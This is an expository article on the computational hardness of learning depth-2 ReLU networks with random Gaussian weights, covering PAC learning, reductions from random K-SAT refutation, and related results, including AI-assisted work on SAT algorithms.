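# The computational hardness of learning neural networks with random weights

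## What it means to learn a neural network efficiently

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple computing units. The numbers attached to the connections between units, called weights, determine which function it is. Learning a network means using examples of its inputs and outputs to predict its output on new inputs. Computational learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies which functions an algorithm can learn this way in a reasonable amount of time. Many of its results on neural networks are negative, showing that under widely believed assumptions, no fast algorithm can learn even quite small networks in general.

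Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, proved that most networks with one hidden layer and random weights are hard to learn when the inputs are unrestricted. Their proof covers weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and several similar ones. Engineers nevertheless train very large networks successfully, and one natural explanation is that other hardness proofs rely on contrived weights, while the weights of real networks look more like random numbers. The theorem counts against this explanation, but how strongly depends on what "learn" and "hard" mean in it.

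### The network and the task

Let the input x be a list of n real numbers. A depth-2 network has one hidden layer, here with m units. Unit i has a weight vector w_i. It computes the weighted sum ⟨w_i, x⟩ of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. This rule, relu(z) = max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Daniely and Vardi add up the m outputs and clip the total to the range from 0 to 1:

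h_W(x) = clip( relu(⟨w_1, x⟩) + … + relu(⟨w_m, x⟩) )

W is the matrix of all n × m weights, and it is the only part of the network the learner does not know. Even a tiny network can compute a familiar function. With two inputs and the weight vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the sum equals |x₁ − x₂|, which is the exclusive-or function when the inputs are 0 or 1.

The target network h_W is the unknown network that produces the labels. The learner receives a sample of pairs (x, h_W(x)), with each x drawn independently from an input distribution D. It must return a predictor h, which is judged by its squared error, the average of (h(x) − h_W(x))² over fresh inputs from D. Daniely and Vardi require a squared error of at most 1/10. This requirement is modest but not trivial, because the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and always predicting 1/2 guarantees only an error of at most 1/4.

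Leslie Valiant introduced the standard criterion for successful learning, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. "Approximately" refers to the tolerated error and "probably" to the tolerated chance of an unlucky sample. Daniely and Vardi require success with probability at least 9/10. A learner is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in n and the other parameters of the problem. The exact tolerances matter little. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that, for yes-or-no labels, repeated runs raise the confidence with little extra computation, and a technique called boosting turns a mediocre learner into an accurate one.

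The definition is demanding because one algorithm must succeed for every target in the class and every input distribution. Theorists often picture an adversary who knows the algorithm and picks both the target and the distribution. A hardness theorem then means that each efficient algorithm fails on at least one such choice. Different algorithms may fail on different choices, so the theorem does not identify a single network that is hard for all of them.

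### Predictors of any form

The learner described so far may be improper, meaning that it can return any predictor that is fast to evaluate, whereas a proper learner must return a network with the target's architecture. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that the task would be trivial without the speed requirement, because the learner could postpone all its work until prediction time.

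Letting a learner return a function outside the class it is learning can decide whether a problem is easy. A 3-term DNF formula is a yes-or-no function of n bits of the form "A or B or C", where each of A, B and C is a conjunction of conditions on single bits. Servedio describes how to turn any graph into a set of labelled examples that some 3-term DNF fits exactly when the graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. This colouring problem is a classic intractable problem, so a fast proper learner is very unlikely to exist. But the distributive law turns every 3-term DNF into a conjunction of clauses, each an "or" of at most three conditions. There are only about (2n)³ possible clauses, so a learner can start with all of them, remove each one that a positive example violates, and return the conjunction of the rest in polynomial time.

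The same split between proper and improper learning appears in neural networks. Deciding whether a threshold network with three computing nodes can fit a given set of examples is NP-hard, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns against reading that as a limit on prediction. For a single ReLU, *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) gives evidence that proper learning is harder than improper learning, and raises the possibility that the problem becomes tractable only when learners use networks much larger than the target. Practitioners already train oversized networks, which makes them improper learners, so a lower bound against proper learners alone would not apply to them. The central theorems in this area are lower bounds against improper learners, which also cover proper learners because every proper learner meets the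 looser rule.

### Enough data, not enough time

How many examples determine the answer, and how much computation does it take to extract it? The two quantities can lie very far apart. For a finite class of H candidate functions, Servedio gives a simple bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate that agrees with

(1/ε) · (ln H + ln(1/δ))

random examples errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs.

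The bound applies to a pseudorandom function family, a standard object in cryptography. Each function in the family has a secret key, here of 100 bits, and anyone who holds the key can evaluate the function quickly. There are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, so for ε = δ = 1/10 the bound is about 717 examples. A learner with unlimited time could try every key and keep one that fits, which takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ trials, more than 10³⁰. If the family is secure, no shortcut exists, even with extra data, because by definition no efficient procedure can tell a function in the family from a truly random one. An efficient learner would make this possible, since its predictor could be tested on a few fresh examples. The predictor would do well if the function has a key and no better than chance if the function is random.

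If each weight takes b bits to store, there are at most 2 to the power bnm networks, so the same count gives a sufficient sample size that grows in proportion to bnm. For small networks, the difficulty is finding a network that fits the sample, not getting enough data.

### What the theorems assume

No one can currently prove such difficulty without assumptions. P is the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. Servedio notes that if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find a candidate that fits the data in any reasonable class of candidates, and everything in this area would be learnable. Every hardness theorem here must therefore assume at least that P ≠ NP.

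That assumption appears to be too weak to prove hardness for improper learners. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) explain why in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*. The usual proof encodes a hard problem as the question of whether any function in the class fits a labelled sample. A proper learner answers this question because it can return a good fit only if one exists in the class. An improper learner may fit the labels with a function from outside the class, so its success doesn't show whether any function in the class fits them. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao (2008) showed that proving improper hardness from NP-hardness by certain standard kinds of reduction would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that most theorists believe is infinite.

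Blanc and colleagues got around this barrier, but their hardness result holds only when examples are scarce. In their construction, the examples reveal, bit by bit, an encoded solution to a hard logical puzzle. A learner with only about log n examples must in effect solve the puzzle, which takes more than polynomial time if P ≠ NP, but a learner with a number of examples proportional to n can read the solution from them. The result therefore does not rule out efficient learning when the learner may collect any polynomial number of examples.

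To rule out improper learners as well, theorists start from problems that they believe to be hard on typical, randomly generated instances. The argument works for the same reason as the one based on pseudorandom functions. An efficient learner reads a limited number of bits, so it can return only a limited number of different predictors. If the labels in a large sample are coin flips, then with overwhelming probability none of these predictors fits them well, whatever its form. One could therefore use any efficient learner for the class, proper or improper, to distinguish genuine labels from coin flips by checking how well its predictor fits the sample. A reduction converts instances of the assumed-hard problem into samples of these two kinds, so such a learner would solve that problem efficiently.

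Such a proof is conditional. It shows that a fast learner would yield a fast algorithm for a problem that has no known one, so we can be no more confident in the lower bound than in the assumption that the problem is hard. Such assumptions can be false. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz based their 2013 theorems on a broad new conjecture about random constraint problems, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer soon refuted with an efficient algorithm. The method remained useful because others could apply it with more conservative assumptions.

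### Worst-case hardness of depth-2 networks

The main lower bounds for depth-2 networks come from the problem of learning intersections of halfspaces. A halfspace is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, and an intersection of m halfspaces is the region where all m overlap. If the halfspaces are defined by the conditions ⟨w_i, x⟩ ≤ 0, the sum of the relu(⟨w_i, x⟩) is zero exactly when x satisfies all of them. If the inputs are bits, the weights are integers, and one input is fixed at 1 to supply the thresholds, the sum is at least 1 whenever x violates a condition. Clipping the sum at 1 then gives a network that outputs 0 inside the region and 1 outside it. An algorithm that can learn depth-2 networks with m hidden units can therefore learn intersections of m halfspaces.

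Klivans and Sherstov proved in 2006 that learning an intersection of n^ε halfspaces is hard, for any constant ε > 0, if it is hard to find short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). In *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014), Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows faster than log n, assuming that no efficient algorithm can refute random K-SAT formulas. They add that, for yes-or-no labels, no efficient learner can beat random guessing by more than a negligible margin on every instance.

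Later work trades the number of units against the strength of the assumption:

- *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) reaches any number of hidden units that grows with n, however slowly, under the less standard assumption that local pseudorandom generators exist.
- Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, needs slightly more than log log n halfspaces and returns to lattice problems.
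- Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, obtains hardness when each halfspace depends on only a few inputs, fewer than log n of them. His assumption concerns learning with errors, the problem of telling noisy linear equations from random ones.

Polynomial-time algorithms do exist for learning a single ReLU with exact labels. The gap between problems known to be easy and those known to be hard is therefore narrow, but some cases remain unresolved. For example, Tiegel notes that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning an intersection of just two halfspaces.

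### Weights, inputs and architecture

In all these theorems the adversary chooses the weights and can hide a cryptographic puzzle in them. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) makes the limitation of such worst-case results explicit for gradient descent, the standard training method. ReLU networks of modest width can compute parities (whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones), which gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps. Gradient descent therefore fails on some targets, but most targets might still be easy.

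Daniely and Vardi draw the weights W at random from a specified distribution instead of letting an adversary choose them. The adversary then sees W and chooses the input distribution. The learner must succeed with probability at least 3/4 over the draw of W and its own coin flips. This task is easier than PAC learning, so a proof that it cannot be done efficiently is a stronger result.

A theorem can restrict the weights, the inputs (for instance, to a Gaussian distribution), or the architecture (chiefly the depth and the number of units). The effect of one restriction can depend on the others. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, observe that depth-2 networks are efficiently learnable when the inputs are Gaussian and the weights satisfy a mild condition, but prove that depth-3 networks are hard to learn under the same restrictions.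 Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define an even more lenient setting called heuristic learnability, in which the target and the inputs both come from distributions fixed in advance and the learner need only predict well on average over the two. A lower bound proved for one of these settings need not hold in a more lenient one.

The word "Gaussian" is especially confusing because it can describe any of three separate random draws. In Daniely and Vardi's theorem, it describes the weights of the target network, which the learner never sees. In *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026), it describes the inputs. That paper gives an efficient algorithm for learning sums of ReLUs with positive coefficients, the form h_W has before clipping, without strong assumptions on the hidden weights. The two results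 are compatible because an adversary chooses the inputs in Daniely and Vardi's theorem, whereas the 2026 algorithm receives inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

In the third use, the random weights are those of the learner's own network before training. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), for example, initializes the first layer of a two-layer network with Gaussian weights of variance 1/d, where d is the input dimension, so that the hidden units initially respond to different features of the data. These weights are part of the algorithm and carry no information about the target. Lower bounds against all efficient algorithms include randomized ones, so they already apply to every efficient training method that starts from Gaussian weights.

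## When a sample counts as realizable by a random-weight network

To prove their theorem on random weights, Daniely and Vardi replace the learning problem with a simpler decision problem, which is to decide whether a random network or a series of coin flips produced the labels in a given batch of examples. The theorem's meaning depends on the exact definitions of both problems, especially the order of events in them.

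### The learning task

The target is again h_W, the clipped sum of m ReLU units with an n × m weight matrix W, where m is at most n. Daniely and Vardi count this as a depth-2 network, although the clipping step can also be written with two more ReLUs, as clip(z) = relu(z) − relu(z − 1).

A weight distribution D_mat is a probability law on such matrices. Learning a D_mat-random network follows a fixed order:

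1. A random draw from D_mat gives the matrix W.
2. An adversary looks at W and picks an input distribution D_W.
3. The learner, which knows neither W nor D_W, receives examples (x, h_W(x)) with x drawn from D_W.
4. The learner returns a predictor h after a running time polynomial in n.

The learner meets the definition if, for every rule that the adversary might use to turn W into D_W,

Pr[ E (h(x) − h_W(x))² ≤ 1/10 ] ≥ 3/4.

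The expectation E is over a fresh input from D_W. The probability is over the draw of W, the random examples, and the learner's internal randomness.

The 3/4 success probability is an average over matrices drawn from D_mat, so a learner could fail on a quarter of them, weighted by D_mat, and still qualify. Taken literally, the hardness theorem therefore implies only that every efficient learner fails more than a quarter of the time against some adversary, which is weaker than "most networks are hard". The proof supports the stronger claim because its reduction hides a fixed puzzle behind freshly drawn weights, and anyone can repeat that step with new weights. Even a learner with a small constant chance of success would therefore solve the puzzle after a few attempts.

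### Three descriptions of a sample

For the decision problem, a sample is a finite list of pairs (x_i, y_i), where each x_i is a vector of n real numbers and each y_i is 0 or 1.

- A sample is **realizable** by a class of functions if some function h in the class satisfies h(x_i) = y_i for every i.
- A sample is **D_mat-realizable** if h_W(x_i) = y_i for every i, where W is a random draw from D_mat. The inputs may depend on W.
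- A sample is **scattered** if its labels are fair coin flips, independent of each other and of the inputs. The inputs can be anything.

Realizability depends only on the list itself, so anyone with enough time could check it. "D_mat-realizable" and "scattered" describe how the list was generated, which can't be determined from the list alone. For example, the single pair (x, 1) could come from a random network or from a coin flip.

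Defining D_mat-realizability to mean that some matrix in the support of D_mat fits the list would make it a property of the list, but for Gaussian weights it would also remove the randomness. The Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so every matrix is in the support, and the question becomes whether any weights at all fit the sample, which is ordinary worst-case realizability. That question is very hard in general. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Bertschinger and colleagues that training a network with one hidden layer is complete for ∃ℝ, meaning that it is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. If each weight is instead +r or −r with equal probability, the support shrinks to 2^(nm) matrices, but a highly atypical matrix still counts as much as a typical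 one.

In Daniely and Vardi's decision problem, a realizable sample is labeled by a network whose weight matrix W is drawn at random from D_mat. A distinguisher receives a sample of polynomial size and must answer "scattered" or "D_mat-realizable". On a scattered sample, it must be right with probability at least 3/4, up to a term that vanishes as n grows, over the labels and its own coin flips. On a D_mat-realizable sample, it must be right with the same probability over W and its own coin flips. The worst-case version, which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used, requires success on every realizable sample, with the probability taken only over the algorithm's coin flips. The random-weight problem is easier because the distinguisher may rely on any feature that nearly all matrices from D_mat share and may fail on the rest.

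With unlimited time, an exhaustive search over networks would solve the decision problem, because coin-flip labels almost never match a pattern that any network could produce. On p inputs, a single unit can separate positive weighted sums from the others in at most (ep/n)^n ways, where e ≈ 2.718. A label is 0 exactly when none of the m sums is positive, so all possible networks together produce at most (ep/n)^(nm) patterns of 0/1 labels. The networks in the theorem have about (log n)² hidden units, so take n = 1,024, m = 100 and p = n³, or about a billion examples. The bound is then less than 2 to the power 2.2 million, out of 2 to the power 1.07 billion possible patterns.

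### From a learner to a distinguisher

The first step of the hardness proof shows that an efficient learner would yield an efficient distinguisher. Suppose a learner for D_mat-random networks uses at most s examples. Daniely and Vardi build a distinguisher for samples of size p = 9s + n:

1. Take the sample S of p labelled pairs.
2. Run the learner, and each time it asks for an example, give it a uniformly random pair from S.
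3. Compute the average squared loss of its predictor h over all p pairs.
4. Answer "D_mat-realizable" if the loss is at most 1/10, and "scattered" otherwise.

Suppose first that S is D_mat-realizable. The adversary can choose the uniform distribution over the inputs in S. This distribution may depend on W, because the inputs do, so a guarantee limited to input distributions chosen before W would not be enough. The learner's guarantee also covers distributions that depend on W. With probability at least 3/4, the predictor's error under this distribution is therefore at most 1/10, and that error equals the loss computed in step 3.

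Now suppose that S is scattered. The learner has seen at most s of the pairs, so at least 8s + n of them, more than 8/9 of the sample, remain unseen. Their labels are coin flips that had no influence on h. Round each prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The rounded predictor is wrong on about half of the unseen pairs, and wherever it is wrong, h itself was at least 1/2 away from the label and so incurs a squared loss of at least 1/4. Up to a vanishing term, the average loss is therefore at least

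8/9 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/9,

which is above the threshold of 1/10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of many independent coin flips strays from its expected value, shows that an unlucky exception is very improbable.

For example, let n = 1,000 and s = 10,000. The sample then has 91,000 pairs, at least 81,000 of them unseen. An average loss of 1/10 means a total loss of 9,100. Each wrong label adds at least 1/4 to the total, so at most 36,400 labels can be wrong. Among 81,000 coin flips, the expected number of wrong labels is 40,500, with a standard deviation of about 142. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of 36,400 or fewer is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

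The rounding step simplifies the argument but weakens the lower bound on the loss by a factor of two. If the label is a fair coin flip, a prediction v has expected squared loss (v − 1/2)² + 1/4, which is at least 1/4. The expected loss on a scattered sample is therefore at least 8/9 × 1/4 = 2/9, and a sample even larger relative to s brings this bound close to 1/4. The threshold of 1/10 can thus be raised, since a learner that guaranteed a squared error of 0.24 would also yield a distinguisher. Always predicting 1/2 achieves 1/4, so no efficient learner can guarantee a fixed improvement on that constant prediction against a worst-case adversary.

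A learner can't make a scattered sample pass as realizable just by memorising. Suppose it stores every example and answers 1/2 on any input it has not seen. On a scattered sample, its loss is zero on the stored pairs and 1/4 on the others, for an average of at least 2/9, so the test correctly answers "scattered". The sample must be several times larger than s, the number of examples the learner uses, because if it contained only the stored pairs, the loss would be zero even on pure noise and the test would fail. Memorising also doesn't satisfy the definition of learning. To guarantee an error of 1/10, the stored inputs must carry at least 60% of the probability, but the adversary can spread the distribution evenly over far more than s points.

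Daniely and colleagues' original 2013 method instead counts the predictors that an efficient learner could return. The argument from unseen labels does not require this count, which is convenient for neural networks because their inputs are real numbers with no fixed length in bits.

Vadhan (2017) gives a shorter version of the argument for classes of yes-or-no functions in *On Learning vs. Refutation*. He takes 10s pairs, trains the learner on s random ones, and tests it on another pair drawn at random from all 10s. If the sample is realizable, a learner with accuracy 2/3 is wrong with probability at most 1/3. If the labels are coin flips, the learner has seen the test pair in training with probability at most 1/10 and otherwise has a 1/2 chance of being right. It is therefore right with probability at most 1/10 + 1/2, and wrong with probability at least 0.4. Repeating the test makes the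 two cases easier to tell apart.

Vadhan also proves the converse. A distinguisher that can tell a function's labels from coin flips can be used to predict the next label slightly better than chance, and boosting turns this advantage into accurate prediction. So for ordinary function classes, learning and distinguishing are equally hard up to polynomial factors. Daniely and Vardi's theorem needs only the direction from learner to distinguisher.

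### Inputs that depend on the weights

The adversary can construct the hard samples only by looking at W before choosing the inputs. If the weights are Gaussian and a nonzero input x is chosen without knowledge of W, each of the m weighted sums is negative with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the network outputs exactly 0 with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For m = 100 this is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A billion such inputs would almost certainly produce no zero labels, whereas a billion labels chosen by coin flips would include about half a billion zeros, so a distinguisher could tell the two apart by counting zeros.

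An adversary who knows W can produce either label. The columns of a Gaussian matrix are linearly independent with probability 1, so the adversary can find an input that gives the m weighted sums any desired values. Setting them all to −1 yields the label 0, and setting them all to 1 yields the label 1. The adversary could also choose each label by a fair coin flip and then find an input to match. That sample would be D_mat-realizable but not scattered, because the inputs would carry information about the labels. This is why the definition of a scattered sample requires the labels to be independent of the inputs as well as of each other.

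Only the relation between inputs and labels can then show that a network produced the labels, and a hardness proof has to make that relation hard to detect. Daniely and Vardi do so with a reduction from random K-SAT, the problem of recognising that a random logical formula has no solution. If the input distribution is instead fixed before the weights are drawn, *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) gives a polynomial-time learning algorithm for any constant accuracy and constant depth.

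### The probability that a random network fits

Another line of research also tests whether random weights fit a sample, but it fixes the sample before drawing the weights. A procedure called Guess and Check draws networks at random until one fits all the training data, then returns it. Here the learner draws the random network, and the target can be any fixed function.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that this procedure generalises well if a random network has a reasonable chance of computing the same function as the target. Call that chance q. With more than

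(ln(1/q) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples, the network that Guess and Check returns has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε = δ = 1/10, about 783 examples are enough. But the procedure may need as many as 2¹⁰⁰ guesses on average, so the result concerns the amount of data and does not provide an efficient algorithm.

A sample can be D_mat-realizable even though a fresh draw from D_mat has almost no chance of fitting it. Under Gaussian weights, a single pair with a nonzero input and the label 0 makes that chance at most 2⁻ᵐ. With m = (log₂ n)² hidden units, this bound equals n to the power −log₂ n, which shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Guess and Check would therefore take more than polynomial time on Daniely and Vardi's hard samples. By contrast, nearly every random network fits a sample of very long input vectors all labeled 1, and predicting those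 labels is trivial.

Researchers disagree about how well the networks found by guessing generalise in practice. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated the typical test accuracy of networks with two-valued weights that perfectly fit between 30 and 600 training images. Gradient descent generally did better than random sampling, but its advantage shrank as the training set grew. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, that Guess and Check generalises worse as the width increases, and that gradient descent can do better. This dispute is about which of the many fitting networks a learner ends up with. It leaves open how long an efficient algorithm would need to predict labels from a random target, which is the subject of the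 hardness theorem.

### Fractional and noisy labels

The target network can output any number between 0 and 1, but the decision problem allows only the labels 0 and 1. A label such as 0.37 would show that it came from a network rather than a coin flip. It would also help the learner, because a fractional output equals the unclipped sum and so gives an exact linear equation in the weights of the active units. The adversary avoids both problems by choosing only inputs on which the network outputs exactly 0 or 1. A learner must handle every input distribution, but the proof needs only those that give labels of 0 and 1. The hardness result therefore also applies to yes-or-no prediction, because a classifier that is wrong on at most 1/10 of the inputs would have a squared error of at most 1/10.

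Clipping makes such labels easy to arrange. Several hidden units can be active on the same input, and without clipping the output would grow with their number. Clipping turns every total of 1 or more into the same label. Daniely and Vardi leave open whether their theorem holds without clipping.

D_mat-realizability also allows no noise, since W must produce every label exactly. Other hardness proofs use a looser condition. Daniely and colleagues call a sample ε-almost realizable if some function in the class is wrong on at most a fraction ε of it. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) considers the task of telling coin-flip labels from labels that some halfspace predicts with small error. *Agnostic Learning by Refuting* (2017) shows that an algorithm for the corresponding task would be enough to learn from noisy labels (agnostic learning), even though it returns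 no predictor. Li, Ren and Zhong give an equivalence of this kind in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026).

Label noise alone can make an easy class hard to learn. Linear programming finds a halfspace that fits exact labels in polynomial time, but learning halfspaces is hard, under standard assumptions, when an arbitrary small fraction of the labels may be wrong. A hardness theorem for noisy labels therefore leaves open the possibility that the class is easy to learn from correct labels. Daniely and Vardi's theorem rules this out for random-weight networks, because every label in their hard samples is correct.

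## Why depth-2 networks with Gaussian weights are hard to learn

Daniely and Vardi's proof starts from a logic problem that no known fast algorithm can solve and encodes the solution in the weights of a small network. These weights look nothing like random numbers, but a random change of coordinates turns them into exact Gaussian draws without changing any labels.

### The theorem

Let the entries of the n × m weight matrix W be drawn independently from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let m be about (log n)². The network is again the clipped sum h_W, in which every hidden unit has weight 1. Assuming that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard, Daniely and Vardi prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this network. For any small constant ε > 0, this is true even if the adversary may only use inputs of Euclidean length at most n^ε/σ.

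Any number of hidden units that grows faster than log n is enough, and the second-layer weights can be any positive numbers, not just 1. Clipping makes it easy to allow these other weights, because scaling up the inputs pushes every positive total above 1 again.

The bound on the inputs contains σ because the network depends only on products of weights and inputs, so halving every weight and doubling every input does not change the weighted sums. If σ = 1/√n, the bound becomes n^(1/2+ε), slightly more than √n, which is the length of a vector whose n entries are all 1 or −1.

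### Refuting random formulas

A K-SAT formula is a list of clauses over v true-or-false variables. Each clause is an "or" of K literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. To draw a random formula, one picks each clause independently and uniformly from all clauses on K distinct variables.

A fixed assignment makes a random clause false with probability 2⁻ᴷ. A random formula with L clauses therefore has, on average,

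2ᵛ · (1 − 2⁻ᴷ)ᴸ

satisfying assignments. For K = 3, this average tends to zero once L exceeds about 5.2v, so a random formula with many more clauses than that almost certainly has no solution. Recognising this fact about a given formula is called refuting it. In the version that Daniely and Vardi use, an algorithm must answer "satisfiable" with probability at least 3/4 on every satisfiable formula, and "random" with probability at least 3/4 on a random one, up to vanishing terms. It can't rely on superficial statistics, because someone may have built a satisfiable formula to look random.

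Refutation gets easier as the number of clauses grows. *Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovasz theta function* describes a simple method for 3-SAT formulas with cv² clauses, where c > 2/3. Any variable x appears in about 3cv clauses, and setting x to true reduces about half of them to two-literal clauses. This gives a random 2-SAT formula with roughly 3cv/2 clauses, which is more than v. A formula of that size almost certainly has no solution, and fast algorithms can check this. If setting x to false fails in the same way, the whole formula is unsatisfiable. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* applies the idea recursively to larger K, where it needs on the order of v^(K−1) clauses.

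Spectral methods, which turn the formula into a matrix and examine its eigenvalues, need far fewer clauses. The best polynomial-time algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite require about v^⌈K/2⌉ clauses for K ≥ 4 and v^1.5 for K = 3. *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* (Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm, 2016) studies the more demanding task of certifying that no assignment satisfies more than a constant fraction of the clauses. It puts the polynomial-time threshold for that task at about v^(K/2) clauses. Below that threshold, the running time of its algorithms rises smoothly towards that of brute force as the number of clauses falls towards v.

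Daniely and Vardi assume that for every power d there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random K-SAT formulas with v variables and v^d clauses. With v^10 clauses, for example, the algorithms they cite work for K up to 20 but not for K = 21. Uriel Feige's 2002 assumption fixes K = 3 and concerns formulas with only Cv clauses, for every constant C.

### The assumption in 2026

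The evidence consists mostly of proofs that particular methods fail. For example, *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) reports that any resolution proof that a random 3-SAT formula with v^(1.5−ε) clauses is unsatisfiable must have exponential or nearly exponential size. Resolution is a simple proof system that derives new clauses from pairs of old ones. Researchers have proved similar limits for statistical algorithms and for sum-of-squares, a powerful family of methods based on convex optimisation. Servedio describes the K-SAT assumption as considerably weaker and more standard than the conjecture that Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer disproved.

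A formula can have a short proof of unsatisfiability even when nobody knows how to find one. Feige, Kim and Ofek showed that a random 3-SAT formula with about v^1.4 clauses usually has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) called the gap between v^1.4 and v^1.5 more or less the frontier open problem of the field. Daniely and Vardi's assumption is less demanding, since K may grow with the number of clauses. Li and colleagues formulate a version in which the problem stays hard even for algorithms that can consult an all-powerful but untrusted prover. That version is easier to disprove, but they expect that doing so would still take a breakthrough in SAT algorithms.

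The failure of known methods can also be misleading evidence of hardness. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) examines a relative of K-SAT in which each constraint is a linear equation on k bits and a few equations are wrong. Sum-of-squares limits suggest that no algorithm refutes such systems in time n^O(k) when they have at most n^(k/2) equations. But for the related task of detecting a planted solution, the same kind of reasoning wrongly predicts hardness in cases made easy by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. Bangachev adds that a recent refutation algorithm for learning parity with noise, a denser version of the problem, goes beyond the known sum-of-squares limits. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives the first subexponential refutation algorithm for random linear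 systems. However, K-SAT clauses are not linear equations, and subexponential time can be far longer than polynomial time.

AI systems have disproved a better-known assumption about SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT on v variables takes 2^(δv) time for some δ > 0. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm without human input, and the result has a formal proof in the proof checker Lean.

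These algorithms work on every formula, so they can also refute random ones, but they are not fast enough to contradict Daniely and Vardi's assumption. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give OpenAI's running time for K-SAT as a polynomial factor times

2^O(v · log log v / √(log v)).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than v, whereas in a polynomial running time it would be proportional to log v. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant were 3, the bound would beat brute force only for more than about 10¹²⁶ variables. Szeider finds in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

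The new algorithms rule out strengthening the learning theorem to a 2^(δv) lower bound by assuming that refutation takes 2^(δv) time. AI has also contributed directly to refutation research. An interactive session with ChatGPT 5.5 produced one procedure in *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026), which deals with constraints on the order of items rather than K-SAT. None of these results contradicts the random K-SAT assumption, but the fate of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason to be less confident in assumptions that rest on decades of failed attempts to disprove them.

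### From formulas to labelled examples

The reduction has to turn a satisfiable formula into examples labeled by a network, and a random formula into a scattered sample, meaning one whose labels are coin flips. To do this, it swaps the usual roles of formula and assignment, in which the formula is a function and the assignment is its input. In the reduction, the inputs are small formulas, and the hidden satisfying assignment ψ determines the function, which maps each small formula to its truth value under ψ.

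The original clauses are all true under ψ, so on their own they would give only one kind of label. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz found a way to create the other kind without knowing ψ. In simplified form, their procedure is as follows:

1. Split the clauses of the K-SAT formula into groups of m.
2. Flip a fair coin for each group. On heads, discard the group and draw m fresh random clauses in its place.
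3. Negate each group. The negation of "all m clauses are true" is "at least one clause is false", which is a DNF formula with m terms, each an "and" of K literals.
4. Give the DNF the label 0 if the original group stayed, and 1 if fresh clauses replaced it.

If the original formula was random, the kept groups and the fresh groups have the same distribution, so the DNF is independent of the coin, and the sample is scattered.

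Now suppose that ψ satisfies the original formula. In a kept group every clause is true under ψ, so the DNF is false and the label 0 is correct. In a fresh group the label 1 is correct as long as ψ makes at least one of the m new clauses false. The probability that it makes none of them false is

(1 − 2⁻ᴷ)ᵐ.

The network needs one hidden unit for each term in this expression. The sample may contain any polynomial number of examples, and every label has to be correct. If m were a constant times log v, the error probability for each example would be a fixed power of 1/v, and a large enough sample would contain errors. If m grows faster than log v, the error probability eventually falls below one over any polynomial in v.

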